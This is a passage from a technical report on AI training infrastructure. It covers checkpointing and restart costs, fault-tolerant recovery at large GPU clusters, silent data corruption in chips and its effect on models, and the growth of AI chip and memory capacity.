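L(t) = c/t + g·λ·t/2

The first term is the share of time spent saving checkpoints, which is 0.8% for a five-second save every ten minutes. The second term is the share of time spent repeating lost work. The cluster has g·λ failures per hour, and each destroys t/2 of work on average because a failure is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints.

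Saving more often increases the first cost and reduces the second. The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−c/t² + g·λ/2 = 0, so t = √(2c/(g·λ))

At this interval the two losses are equal and total √(2c·g·λ). Young published an equivalent result in 1974.

For Llama 3 405B, a checkpoint holds three four-byte numbers per parameter, or 4.9 terabytes. Meta's storage could write 2 terabytes per second, so a save took about 2.5 seconds. With a failure every 3 hours, or 11,000 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 2.5 × 11,000) = 234 seconds, about 4 minutes. The run then loses 2.1% of its time, half to saving and half to repeating lost work.

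The main job on the Lablup cluster ran on 480 chips, saved a checkpoint in about 18 seconds and failed once in 56 hours. The formula therefore gives a best interval of 45 minutes between checkpoints. The operators saved every 134 minutes, which by the same formula lost them 2.2% of their time instead of the minimum 1.3%. An interval three times too long made little difference because the loss changes slowly near its minimum.

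The loss also grows only with the square root of the number of chips, so a cluster with a hundred times as many chips loses ten times as large a share. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster would fail as often as it could save once it reached around 70 million chips (50,000 hours between failures for each chip ÷ 2.5 seconds per save). Keeping four copies of each chip's state in the memory of other chips, instead of in storage, would cut the save to 0.32 seconds and raise the limit to 560 million chips.

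A cluster that large would train a larger model, which means more data to save, but its network would also have more capacity. When Epoch AI assumes that models grow with the cluster, its lowest estimate of the size at which failures would stop training is 94 billion chips. It concludes that hardware failures will not limit the scale of training.

### The missing restart time

Epoch AI's text describes three costs of a failure: saving checkpoints, repeating work and restarting the system. The formula includes only the first two. A footnote estimates that reading Llama 3's checkpoint back from storage would take about five minutes, but neither the main formula nor the more exact version in the appendix uses this figure. If a restart takes time R, the loss becomes

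L(t) = c/t + g·λ·(t/2 + R)

The best interval stays the same because R does not depend on how often the system saves, but the total loss rises by g·λ·R. For Llama 3, a five-minute restart every three hours adds 2.8 percentage points, for a total loss of about 5%. That fits Meta's report of more than 90% effective training time.

The share of time lost to restarts grows in proportion to the number of chips, so it soon exceeds the other losses. At 100,000 chips with a failure every 30 minutes, the original formula gives a loss of only about 5%. A five-minute restart after each failure would add 17 percentage points, and a ten-minute restart would add 33.

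Even on Lablup's much smaller cluster, restarting after a failure took more time than the failure had erased. A failure erased just under an hour of work on average. Reloading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes, and the median time until training resumed was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when people did.

### How developers shortened restarts

Early large training runs lost far more time to failures than recent ones, even though they used far fewer chips. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta's training of OPT-175B on 992 GPUs was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks. According to a figure cited in *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), dealing with failures took 56% of that model's training time.

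ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has described in detail how it avoids such losses. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report up to 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Their system, ByteRobust, saves time at each stage of a recovery:

- It checks GPUs every 10 seconds and the network every 30. Without such checks, a stalled job may sit idle for half an hour before a timeout reveals the problem.
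- It removes suspect machines without waiting for a full diagnosis. If a job hangs, the system may take out a group of eight machines when only one or two are faulty.
- It keeps spare machines ready with their software loaded. Four spares are enough for a job on 1,024 machines in 99% of cases, because machines rarely fail at the same time.
- It copies the model's state to other machines' memory at every training step, while the chips are busy with other work. This slows training by less than 0.9% and leaves almost nothing to repeat.

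Engineers' deliberate restarts to change the code or data made up 17% of the incidents on ByteDance's platform. ByteRobust holds the less urgent changes until the next failure and installs them during the restart that follows.

| Training run | Chips | Chip-hours per interruption | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 8,000 | about 44% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 51,000 | over 90% |
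| ByteDance, reported in 2025 | 9,600 | not published | up to 97% |
| Meta, reported in 2026 | about 32,000 | 83,000 | 95–97% |

Between the first and last of these runs, the number of chips grew about 32-fold, while the share of time lost fell by a factor of more than ten. Better hardware explains part of this drop, and faster recovery explains the rest. Chips in the last run were about ten times as reliable as those in the first, but the larger cluster still failed about three times as often. The 32,000-GPU run had a failure about every 2.6 hours and lost 3% to 5% of its time, which works out to five to eight minutes per failure.

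### What changes at 100,000 chips

Salpekar and colleagues found that this approach stops working well at 100,000 GPUs, where a failure comes every 18 minutes and a full restart takes up to 10. That leaves as little as 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44% of the time.

Restarting takes longer on larger clusters because some of the steps take more time with more GPUs. Connecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, and connecting 98,000 took about 200. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal one, because the software has to prepare data and compile code. Finding a replacement machine could take another five minutes, though spares mostly remove this delay.

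The time needed to load the checkpoint, by contrast, hardly grew with scale. This weakens Epoch AI's case, which depends on faster ways to save and reload the model, because keeping copies in the memory of neighbouring chips does little to speed up the connections or the first step.

The 44% is a rough figure because it assumes that failures occur at even intervals. If they occur at random, some will happen while the cluster is already restarting and add less than ten minutes of downtime. The cluster is then running whenever no failure has occurred in the last ten minutes, which is e^(−10/18), or 57%, of the time. But neither figure accounts for the work that the cluster has to repeat after each restart.

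The figure of 18 minutes between failures is harder to explain. At the rate Meta measured on 32,000 GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would fail every 50 minutes. With a ten-minute restart, that would leave 80% of the time for training, nearly twice as much as if the cluster failed every 18 minutes.

Salpekar and colleagues call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and don't show how they reached it. It may come from older chips. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues analysed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters of A100s and fitted a model to project failures at larger scales. The larger cluster had about 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each would have about 81 failures a day, or one every 18 minutes.

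The match could be a coincidence. The 100,000-GPU cluster was also new and spread over several buildings, so it may have had more early faults and more network equipment that could fail. Such projections are also unreliable. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure, a failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which would mean one about every five minutes on 100,000.

### Restarting only the affected part

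Meta's solution is to restart only the group of chips in which a failure occurs. Data parallelism already gives each group its own copy of the model. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 H100s into 12 such groups, or replicas, of 8,192 each, so when one restarts, the other 11 continue training with slightly less text per step.

The replicas normally combine their gradients after every step through communication software that requires a fixed list of members. Meta wrote a replacement in which ordinary processors track which replicas are working, while the GPUs still move the data. In tests, the replacement was about as fast as the standard software.

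The returning replica also has to catch up on the training it missed, so it copies the latest state from a healthy replica while the others train the next step. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero, which leaves the total unchanged, and receives the same update as the others. All 12 replicas then have identical parameters, and the other 11 did not have to wait for a full restart.

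By Meta's calculation, the whole cluster now stops for 3 minutes after each failure, runs with 11 of its 12 replicas for 7, and runs at full strength for the remaining 8. Effective training time is therefore (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18, or 80%. (The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%.)

The three minutes also appear to include two fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. In the actual test, the cluster stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and another 100 seconds when it rejoined. Those delays would make the result about 72%. The test included only one deliberate failure because time on 98,000 GPUs is too expensive for many repetitions.

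The benefit depends heavily on how often failures come. The table uses Meta's assumptions for the two methods and changes only the failure rate.

| Time between failures at 100,000 chips | Whole cluster restarts (10 minutes) | One replica restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes (Meta's figure) | 44% | 80% |
| 30 minutes (Llama 3's rate) | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes (rate on 32,000 GPUs) | 80% | 93% |

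Increasing the time between failures from 18 minutes to 50 under the old recovery method gains as much as switching to the new method at 18 minutes. Sturdier hardware and better recovery software can therefore largely substitute for each other, and developers can change the software without waiting for a new generation of chips.

A possible drawback is that the model trains on a varying amount of text per step. Meta tested the effect of this on 256 GPUs, using small models with 3 billion active parameters each. Even when three replicas at a time were missing for thousands of steps, the models performed about as well as those trained without failures. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that these results may not carry over to a model with trillions of parameters, but almost no one can afford to run the comparison at that scale.

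### New chips and slow chips

The newest hardware is often the least reliable. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, describes training on a new type of accelerator. A cluster of just over 1,600 of these chips had 5.5 disruptions a day at first, or one per 7,000 chip-hours. That was about 12 times the rate per chip-hour on Meta's 32,000 GPUs. Jobs on more than 1,440 chips typically ran for 2.7 hours before they failed. Many failed within 20 minutes, before training began, because some machines were faulty from the start.

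Microsoft began testing machines before each job and automated recovery from failures. Between March and July 2025, the average recovery time fell from two and a half hours to about ten minutes. If a job runs for 2.7 hours between failures, the faster recovery alone raises the share of time spent training from about 52% to 94%.

The cluster's effective use rose even more over those months, from 12% to 94%. Fewer failures can't explain all of that increase, because 86% of the chip-hours were already available in March and most of those went unused.

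Lablup's B200s, which were also new, failed once per 27,000 chip-hours, three times as often as the H100s in Meta's 2026 record. A developer who moves to faster chips as soon as they appear may therefore lose some of the added speed to failures in the first few months.

Some faulty parts, such as overheating chips, slow down instead of stopping. These faults, which engineers call gray failures, delay the whole training run. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, cite evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. They built software that measures each connection during training and sends less data over the slow ones. In simulations of large clusters, the software made training up to five times faster when connections were degraded, but they tested the full system on only eight GPUs.

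Counts of interruptions don't include the time lost to slow components, which may be large. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a study in which slow components delayed 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs, and those jobs took 35% longer on average. Another study it cites found that slow workers wasted about 10% of all GPU-hours, mostly because of uneven workloads and software pauses, which better hardware would not fix.

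### Failures while a model serves users

A finished model is easier to protect than one in training, because its parameters don't change and there is no progress to lose. Providers also run many separate copies. Doubling the number of copies doubles the number of failures, but each failure then affects half as large a share of users.

A single copy can still span hundreds of chips. DeepSeek-V3 used at least 320 GPUs to generate text in its developer's own service. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, such a system would fail about once every six and a half days. If it restarted in a minute or two, it would lose less than 0.03% of its time, so the main problem would be the delay for people using that copy rather than the loss of total capacity.

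Huawei's ReviveMoE system shortens the delay by avoiding a full restart. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 on 80 of Huawei's chips and simulated the failure of one. A full restart took 83 seconds, even with much of the preparation done in advance, while ReviveMoE took about 10.

When a chip fails, the system moves its users to other chips. The users' caches are lost, but their prompts and the text written so far survive in ordinary memory. The new chip processes both in parallel, as one long prompt, and continues from the same word. Meanwhile, the remaining chips reconnect without the failed one, using code that Huawei compiled in advance for this situation.

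The failed chip may have held the only copy of some of the model's experts. The system can either load them onto another chip, which raises the recovery time to about 53 seconds, or continue without them. Disabling one expert in 32 lowered the average score on a set of standard tests from 68.3% to about 68%. Disabling half of the experts, chosen to do the most damage, lowered the average to 54% and the score on a test of school mathematics from 64% to 11%.

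A ten-second pause is a minor annoyance in a conversation, but a car on a motorway travels 300 metres in that time. Driving and other tasks with physical deadlines need a second computer that is already running. ReviveMoE also handles only one failed chip at a time, so a power cut or a broken network would still stop the service.

### When more chips stop helping

In training, a developer can make up for lost time by adding chips, but only up to a point. If failures arrive at random and each one stops the whole cluster for a time R, the cluster's progress is proportional to

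g × e^(−g·λ·R)

The first factor is the number of chips and the second is the share of time they are running. Progress peaks at g = 1 ÷ (λ·R), where the average time between failures equals the time a restart takes. With one failure per 50,000 chip-hours and a ten-minute restart, the peak is at 300,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure of 70 million comes from the same test, applied to the checkpoint instead of the restart.

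At peak training speed, the chips train only 37% of the time, and adding more slows the run. With Meta's two failure rates for a 100,000-chip cluster, the peak is at 180,000 or 500,000 chips. These figures are probably too high, because restarts take longer as the cluster grows. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, but it uses fewer, newer chips.

Failures can therefore make a larger run impossible, in the sense that spending more would not speed it up, but only if every failure stops every chip. Shortening each full stop from ten minutes to three raises the peak from 300,000 chips to a million, and Meta expects to shorten the stops further by detecting failures faster. Epoch AI is probably right that failures will not cap the scale of training, but its conclusion depends on engineering that its formula leaves out.

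In the runs that developers have carried out, failures have made training slower and more expensive. At 95% to 97% effective training time, a run takes 3% to 5% longer than it would on perfect hardware. At 80%, it takes 25% longer, and at 44%, it takes more than twice as long.

At $2 per hour each, 100,000 H100s cost about $440 million for three months, so losing 20% of that time wastes nearly $90 million. That loss is a strong reason to buy sturdier hardware and hire good engineers, but it did not stop OpenAI from training GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs.

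## Hardware errors that go unnoticed

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. Unlike a crash, it doesn't alert the operators, so a training run or a finished model continues with the wrong numbers.

### How a chip gets a sum wrong

Some errors come from outside the chip. A particle from a cosmic ray, or from traces of radioactive material in the packaging, can disturb the charge in a circuit and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. In a Belgian election in 2003, a voting computer gave one candidate 4,096 votes too many. Flipping one bit can change a number by exactly that amount (2¹²), and a stray particle was the most likely explanation. After such an error, the same chip will do the same sum correctly the next time.

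Other errors recur because of a flaw in the chip. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) traces them to manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, weak structures that fail early in use, and wear. Many of these flaws affect timing. An H100's clock ticks nearly two billion times per second, so a signal has about half a nanosecond to cross a circuit before the chip records whatever value has arrived. Engineers leave some margin, but transistors slow down as they age and when the voltage drops. The signal in a weak circuit may then arrive too late, perhaps only when the chip is hot or when particular numbers send the signal along the slowest path. Meta (2025) tests its machines throughout their working lives because a device may start to fail only after months of use.

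Error-correcting memory catches many flipped bits in stored data. A typical design keeps eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, enough to repair any single flipped bit and to detect any two. But the memory cannot detect arithmetic mistakes. If a faulty multiplier makes 6 × 7 equal 46, the memory computes valid check bits for 46 and stores it without detecting an error.

Two papers from 2021 showed that unnoticed hardware errors occur constantly in large data centres. In *Cores that don't count*, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. One core encrypted data incorrectly but could decrypt its own output, while any other core that decrypted it got gibberish. At Meta, Harish Dixit and colleagues found a processor that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. Software used the result as a file size,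 so it treated full files as empty and lost them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Meta tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors, which suggests that roughly one machine in a thousand is affected.

### How often training runs meet them

Meta attributed six of Llama 3's 419 unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Both figures appear in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). ByteDance has since published a better count, because it checked for errors during training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours.

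| Training | GPU-hours | Events | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 21 million | 6 | 3.5 million |
| Meta's run on about 32,000 GPUs | about 56 million | 37 | 1.5 million |
| ByteDance | 35 million | 18 | 1.9 million |

At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, close to Google's estimate, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one every 19 hours. That makes silent errors roughly 20 to 70 times rarer than the interruptions Meta recorded in its two runs. The counts leave out errors that nobody noticed, and Meta's 37 also include runs that stopped with an undefined value, which can have other causes.

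Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 of those interruptions to seven servers. Some investigations took days. In one, they found that 32 consecutive parameters, out of 2 trillion in the model, had jumped above 10⁷. They worked out which server held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

A faulty GPU can be hard to identify because its errors may be intermittent. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a GPU they knew to be defective. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. In another ByteDance case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss, which measures the model's prediction error, jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped again in the fifth and sixth at different steps.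 A software bug would usually appear at the same step in each run.

That case comes from *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made them more often over time.

### Breaking the hardware on purpose

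Real faults are too rare and irregular for controlled experiments, so Tyagi and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, created artificial ones. They simulated the H100's circuit design with one point stuck at 0 or 1 and recorded the patterns of wrong numbers it produced. They then trained small GPT-2 language models, with 124 million or 355 million parameters, on 16 GPUs. During training, software corrupted one GPU's results with the patterns that the chip's own error detection had missed. They trained 7,664 models from scratch this way, varying how often the fault occurred, when it began and which calculations it affected.

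In 57% to 76% of the runs, depending on the model and number format, the finished model's score for predicting text was within 1% of that of a model trained without faults. Errors in up to 1 in 100 training steps did not measurably change this score. The fault did harm when it struck at least 1 in 20 steps.

Even with a fault at every step and 16-bit FP16 numbers, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) But one run in 20 ended at 192 or higher.

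Some faults made the loss jump, after which training either recovered or got steadily worse. With others, the loss settled slightly too high without jumping, or looked normal while the parameters drifted away from those of the fault-free model. Some models with normal-looking perplexity still scored lower on two tests of language understanding, so an engineer who watched only the loss would have missed the damage.

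The number format strongly affected how a run failed. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Format | Same quality, to within 1% | Quality changed | No usable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Training in FP8 crashed most often but almost never produced a subtly worse model. This may be preferable, since engineers can see a crash and restart. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the narrower range of the lower-precision formats. That can't be the whole explanation, because BF16 has a much wider range than FP16 and still crashed more often.

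The experiment's main weakness is its small scale. One faulty GPU in 16 has far more influence than one in 16,000, and the behaviour of a 355-million-parameter model may not carry over to a trillion-parameter model.

Ma and colleagues studied real faults by training the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. In the worst case, the errors in a gradient were 5.1% as large as the gradient. The loss during pretraining was nearly identical on all the machines, although the models' parameters slowly diverged.

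The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, to answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and their answers differed from its model's no more than if the training examples had come in another order. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training and the model's accuracy on one test fell to zero, compared with 91% on the healthy machine. Two other machines had similar jumps in the middle of the same task, early enough for their models to recover.

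### Faults while a model is answering

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) ran three trained open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 sets of questions. They flipped one bit during each answer, either in a stored parameter or in the result of a calculation.

Average accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 83.7% to 79.5% when a bit flipped during the calculation of the first token. On a programming test, it fell from 42.4% to 37.4% when the flip changed a stored parameter. These were about the largest losses. Flips after the first token made almost no difference on multiple-choice questions, because the model had already given its answer.

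Most of the damage came from a single bit position. A computer stores a decimal number in two main parts, the digits and an exponent that sets the scale. In FP16, flipping the lowest digit bit turns 0.5 into 0.5005, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 32,768. For one model, flips of that top bit cut accuracy on the yes-or-no questions to 63%, while flips elsewhere left it at 80% or higher.

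Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the GPU's individual instructions, which also affected the memory addresses that programs use to find their data. One flip disrupted 21.7% of runs, and eight flips disrupted 85.6%. Many of these runs crashed instead of returning a wrong answer that could be mistaken for a right one, often because the program tried to use an address that did not exist.

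Both studies probably give an inaccurate picture of what a real defect does. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and found that about half of the wrong values were simply zero. Among the rest, fewer than 40% had only one flipped bit. Exponent bits, where flips do the most harm, flipped least often. But a fault in the circuits that schedule work could corrupt 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks, far more than a single flip.

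### Where tolerance for noise runs out

These results bear on a popular argument that AI doesn't need perfect hardware. Neural networks learn from noisy gradients, and they work well with numbers rounded to 8 or even 4 bits. Proponents of the argument see a hardware error as just more noise, so they expect networks to tolerate it too.

Neural networks tolerate rounding errors better than they tolerate some hardware errors. Rounding errors are small and fall about equally on both sides of the right answer, so they largely cancel when a network adds up thousands of terms. A hardware error may be enormous, and it may push the result in the same direction every time.

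Suppose 1,000 groups of chips average their gradients and one group's value is wrong. If that value is twice what it should be, the average is off by 0.1%. If a flipped exponent bit makes it 65,536 times too large, the average is about 66 times too large, even if the other 999 values are correct. The 32 bad parameters in Meta's model made up less than one in 60 billion of the total, but they mattered because their values were so large.

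Networks also have some protection against large errors. Many layers rescale their values, which shrinks an outlier before it reaches the next layer. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy suffered more from faults in the last three or four layers, where few layers remain to correct them. In training, software commonly limits the size of each update, so one extremely large gradient wastes a step but doesn't ruin the model. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the gradients for the parameters did little harm, partly because the GPUs average those gradients. Errors in the values passed between layers did much more harm because the GPUs don't average those values.

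A network can therefore tolerate errors that are small, rare or early enough for later training to correct. It is much less protected against huge values, faults that recur over many steps, and errors just before training ends. The argument also doesn't cover the rest of the program, where a small error in a count or an address is as harmful as a large one. In one ByteDance incident, a GPU miscounted how many tokens to send to each of a model's experts, and the program crashed because the data no longer fitted the space set aside for it.

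### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A machine's design can also make it tolerant of errors. In lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer from parts that occasionally fail.

The simplest version uses three copies of a part and takes a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

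3p² − 2p³

At p = 1%, that is about 0.03%. But the component that counts the votes can also fail, and the machine can't be more reliable than the last component that does this.

Von Neumann avoided relying on a single final voter by carrying each signal on a bundle of many wires. His machine treats the signal as a 1 if nearly all the wires carry a 1. Between calculations, a layer of voters reduces the errors in the bundle, with each voter outputting the majority value of three wires chosen at random. If 10% of the wires are wrong and each voter fails 0.5% of the time, about 3.3% of the wires are wrong after one layer and about 0.8% after another. Some errors always remain, but too few to change the value of the signal.

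As long as each part fails less than about 1% of the time, larger bundles of wires can make the whole machine as reliable as anyone wants, but the bundles must be very large. For parts that fail once in 200 operations, von Neumann calculated that a bundle of 1,000 wires would still go wrong about 3% of the time, while a bundle of 10,000 would go wrong about one time in six billion.

The brain relies on large numbers in a similar way. In 1994 Christina Allen and Charles Stevens reported that, at synapses in a part of the brain important for memory, more than half of arriving spikes produced no response in the receiving neuron. If each of 100 synapses passes on a spike 30% of the time, the total typically varies by about 15% from one occasion to the next, compared with only 1.5% for 10,000 synapses. Each spike also counts about as much as any other, so the brain has no equivalent of the top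 exponent bit.

The parts of the human brain are far less reliable than transistors, so human-level decisions do not require near-perfect components. They do require a way to keep errors from accumulating. Redundancy works only if the copies fail independently, because three chips with the same design flaw may all produce the same wrong answer.

### What protection costs

Chip designers could copy von Neumann's approach directly, but Tung and colleagues estimate that detecting errors would take twice the hardware and correcting them three times as much. A developer training on 100,000 GPUs would have to buy another 100,000 to detect errors or 200,000 to correct them. Developers instead use cheaper methods that check only part of the work or wait for signs of an error.

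Screening removes some faulty chips before they do damage, but it misses many. Zheng and colleagues report that standard stress tests miss over 60% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, write that offline diagnostic suites find about 70% but take more than eight hours to identify one faulty GPU. The two figures may come from different tests. A chip can pass because its fault appears only in calculations with particular numbers, or because the chip hasn't aged enough to show it.

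Engineers can also repeat a calculation on another chip and compare the results, provided the software fixes all the random choices and the order in which it adds numbers. Meta repeats short training runs under these conditions and looks for machines whose checkpoints differ. ByteDance's SDCHunter system splits a suspect cluster into two halves that process the same text, and compares their results at a few points in the model. These comparisons add 3% to the running time during the search. By the time its paper was written, the system had handled 40 incidents and cut diagnosis from days to under an hour.

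Finding a fault by repetition takes a great deal of computation if the fault rarely appears. Zheng and colleagues estimate that the usual software method needs about 3% of the computation of a full training run to track down a fault that appears in 1% of replays. For a fault that appears in 0.01% of replays, they estimate that it needs nearly three times as much computation as the whole run.

Checksums can catch an error as it happens. To check the product of two matrices, A × B, the chip adds up each row of B, multiplies A by the resulting column, and compares the answer with the row totals of the product. For matrices 4,000 numbers wide, this takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic of the full multiplication. But rounding makes the totals differ slightly even on a chip with no faults, and Ma and colleagues found that checksums could not reliably distinguish faults from rounding errors.

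Lei and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the checksums at higher precision and treating a mismatch only as a possible error. Their system, Aegis, repeats the suspect calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. On runs with around 10,000 GPUs, it slowed training by 0.86%, and other methods found only one incident that it had missed. Most of the errors it caught had not triggered the usual checks for infinite or undefined values. This agrees with Tung and colleagues' simulation, in which such values made up only 1% of corruptions.

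Other recent methods also add little computation. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) protects the calculations in which errors do lasting harm, and slows the training of two small models by 1.65% to 6.76%. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that checks for suspicious parameter updates and recomputes the latest step when it finds one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

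For finished models, Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and starting again if the two differ. In their tests this caught 82% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by 3.4%. But they tested one-off errors. If a defective chip makes the same mistake both times, the tokens will match, and only a second chip would reveal the error.

Designers of vehicles and aircraft do pay for full duplication. Many car control chips contain paired cores that run the same instructions and compare every result. When Tesla presented its driving computer in 2019, it said that two chips would each plan the car's next move and that the car would act only if the plans agreed. A disagreement between two processors reveals an error but not which processor made it, so the system needs a safe fallback, such as braking gently to a stop. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so the Boeing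 777 has three main flight computers. Each has three processors of different makes, so a flaw in one design is unlikely to affect them all.

A second chip adds a small percentage to the price of a car and a much smaller percentage to the price of an aircraft. Duplicating a data centre costs billions, but unlike a car, a training run can usually return to a checkpoint after an error.

### Bad decisions with a known hardware cause

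There is no public count of bad decisions by AI systems caused by hardware faults. The cases in ByteDance's and Meta's records are damaged training runs, which engineers investigated because a lot of money was at stake. A single wrong chatbot answer caused by a hardware fault looks like any other mistake by the model, so hardly anyone investigates it.

The fleet studies allow a rough upper estimate. Suppose one machine in 1,000 is defective, as in Meta's 2021 tests, and the provider never notices. If that machine corrupted every answer it gave, and every corrupted answer was wrong, faults would spoil 0.1% of all answers. Both assumptions are far too pessimistic. In ByteDance's replays, some defective GPUs produced a wrong number only once in 100 million attempts, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a flipped bit in every answer usually lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points.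 If the fault made one in 20 of the defective machine's answers wrong, the share of all answers spoiled would be 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

One of the models in those experiments, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, got 16% of the yes-or-no questions wrong without any hardware fault. Better models make fewer mistakes, but on difficult work their error rates are still well above 0.1%. Perfect chips would therefore remove only a very small share of the bad answers AI systems now give. The exception is when a fault during training has damaged the model itself, because every copy would then repeat the error, even on hardware that works correctly.

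## Supply of chips, memory and electric power

A chip design adds to the world's computing capacity only once factories have made the chips and data centres have the space and electricity to run them. Capacity therefore depends on how much each chip can do and how many chips companies can make, house and power.

### How fast capacity is growing

According to Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when Nvidia began selling H100s in large numbers, it grew roughly sixfold. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year, so buyers must also have spent nearly 70% more on chips each year (2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.68). The extra spending accounts for slightly more than half of the 2.5-fold growth.

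Computing power can grow more through higher chip output than through better chips over short periods too. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was only about 21% more powerful. That quarter's output exceeded OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

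Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also depends on who sells the chip. By Epoch AI's estimates, a TPU v6e costs Google about $4,000 and has 93% of the computing power of an H100, which sells for about $25,000. Google therefore gets nearly six times as much performance per dollar as a buyer of H100s, largely because it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. If Nvidia cut its prices, average performance per dollar would rise even if the chips were no better.

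The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2. At the utilisation Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, that would be just enough for a three-month training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, a size close to the efficiency limit.

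### Why operations per second mislead

H100-equivalents usually measure only peak arithmetic speed. This is a reasonable guide to training capacity, but the capacity to run a finished model also depends on memory and the links between chips.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters fill 500 gigabytes of memory at four bits each, and that its cache takes 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of text, or about 4.5 gigabytes for a coding agent with 128,000 tokens.

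A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. Loading the parameters leaves 140 gigabytes, enough for 31 such agents, or about four per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, enough for roughly 4,500 agents, or 62 per chip. By this count, a GB300 chip can hold 16 times as many agents as an H100, though its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The rack could not serve all its agents quickly, because reading that much memory takes at least 36 milliseconds per token.

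Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed a measure that includes memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes how this Inference Performance Index works. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Fix the workload, in this case the requests that AI agents make, so that every chip has the same job.
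2. Model how much of that work each type of chip can do, allowing for the trade-off between throughput and the speed each user gets.
3. Compare the result with that of a GB300, which gives each chip a rating in GB300-equivalents.
4. Combine the ratings with the number of chips sold to get the capacity of the whole world.

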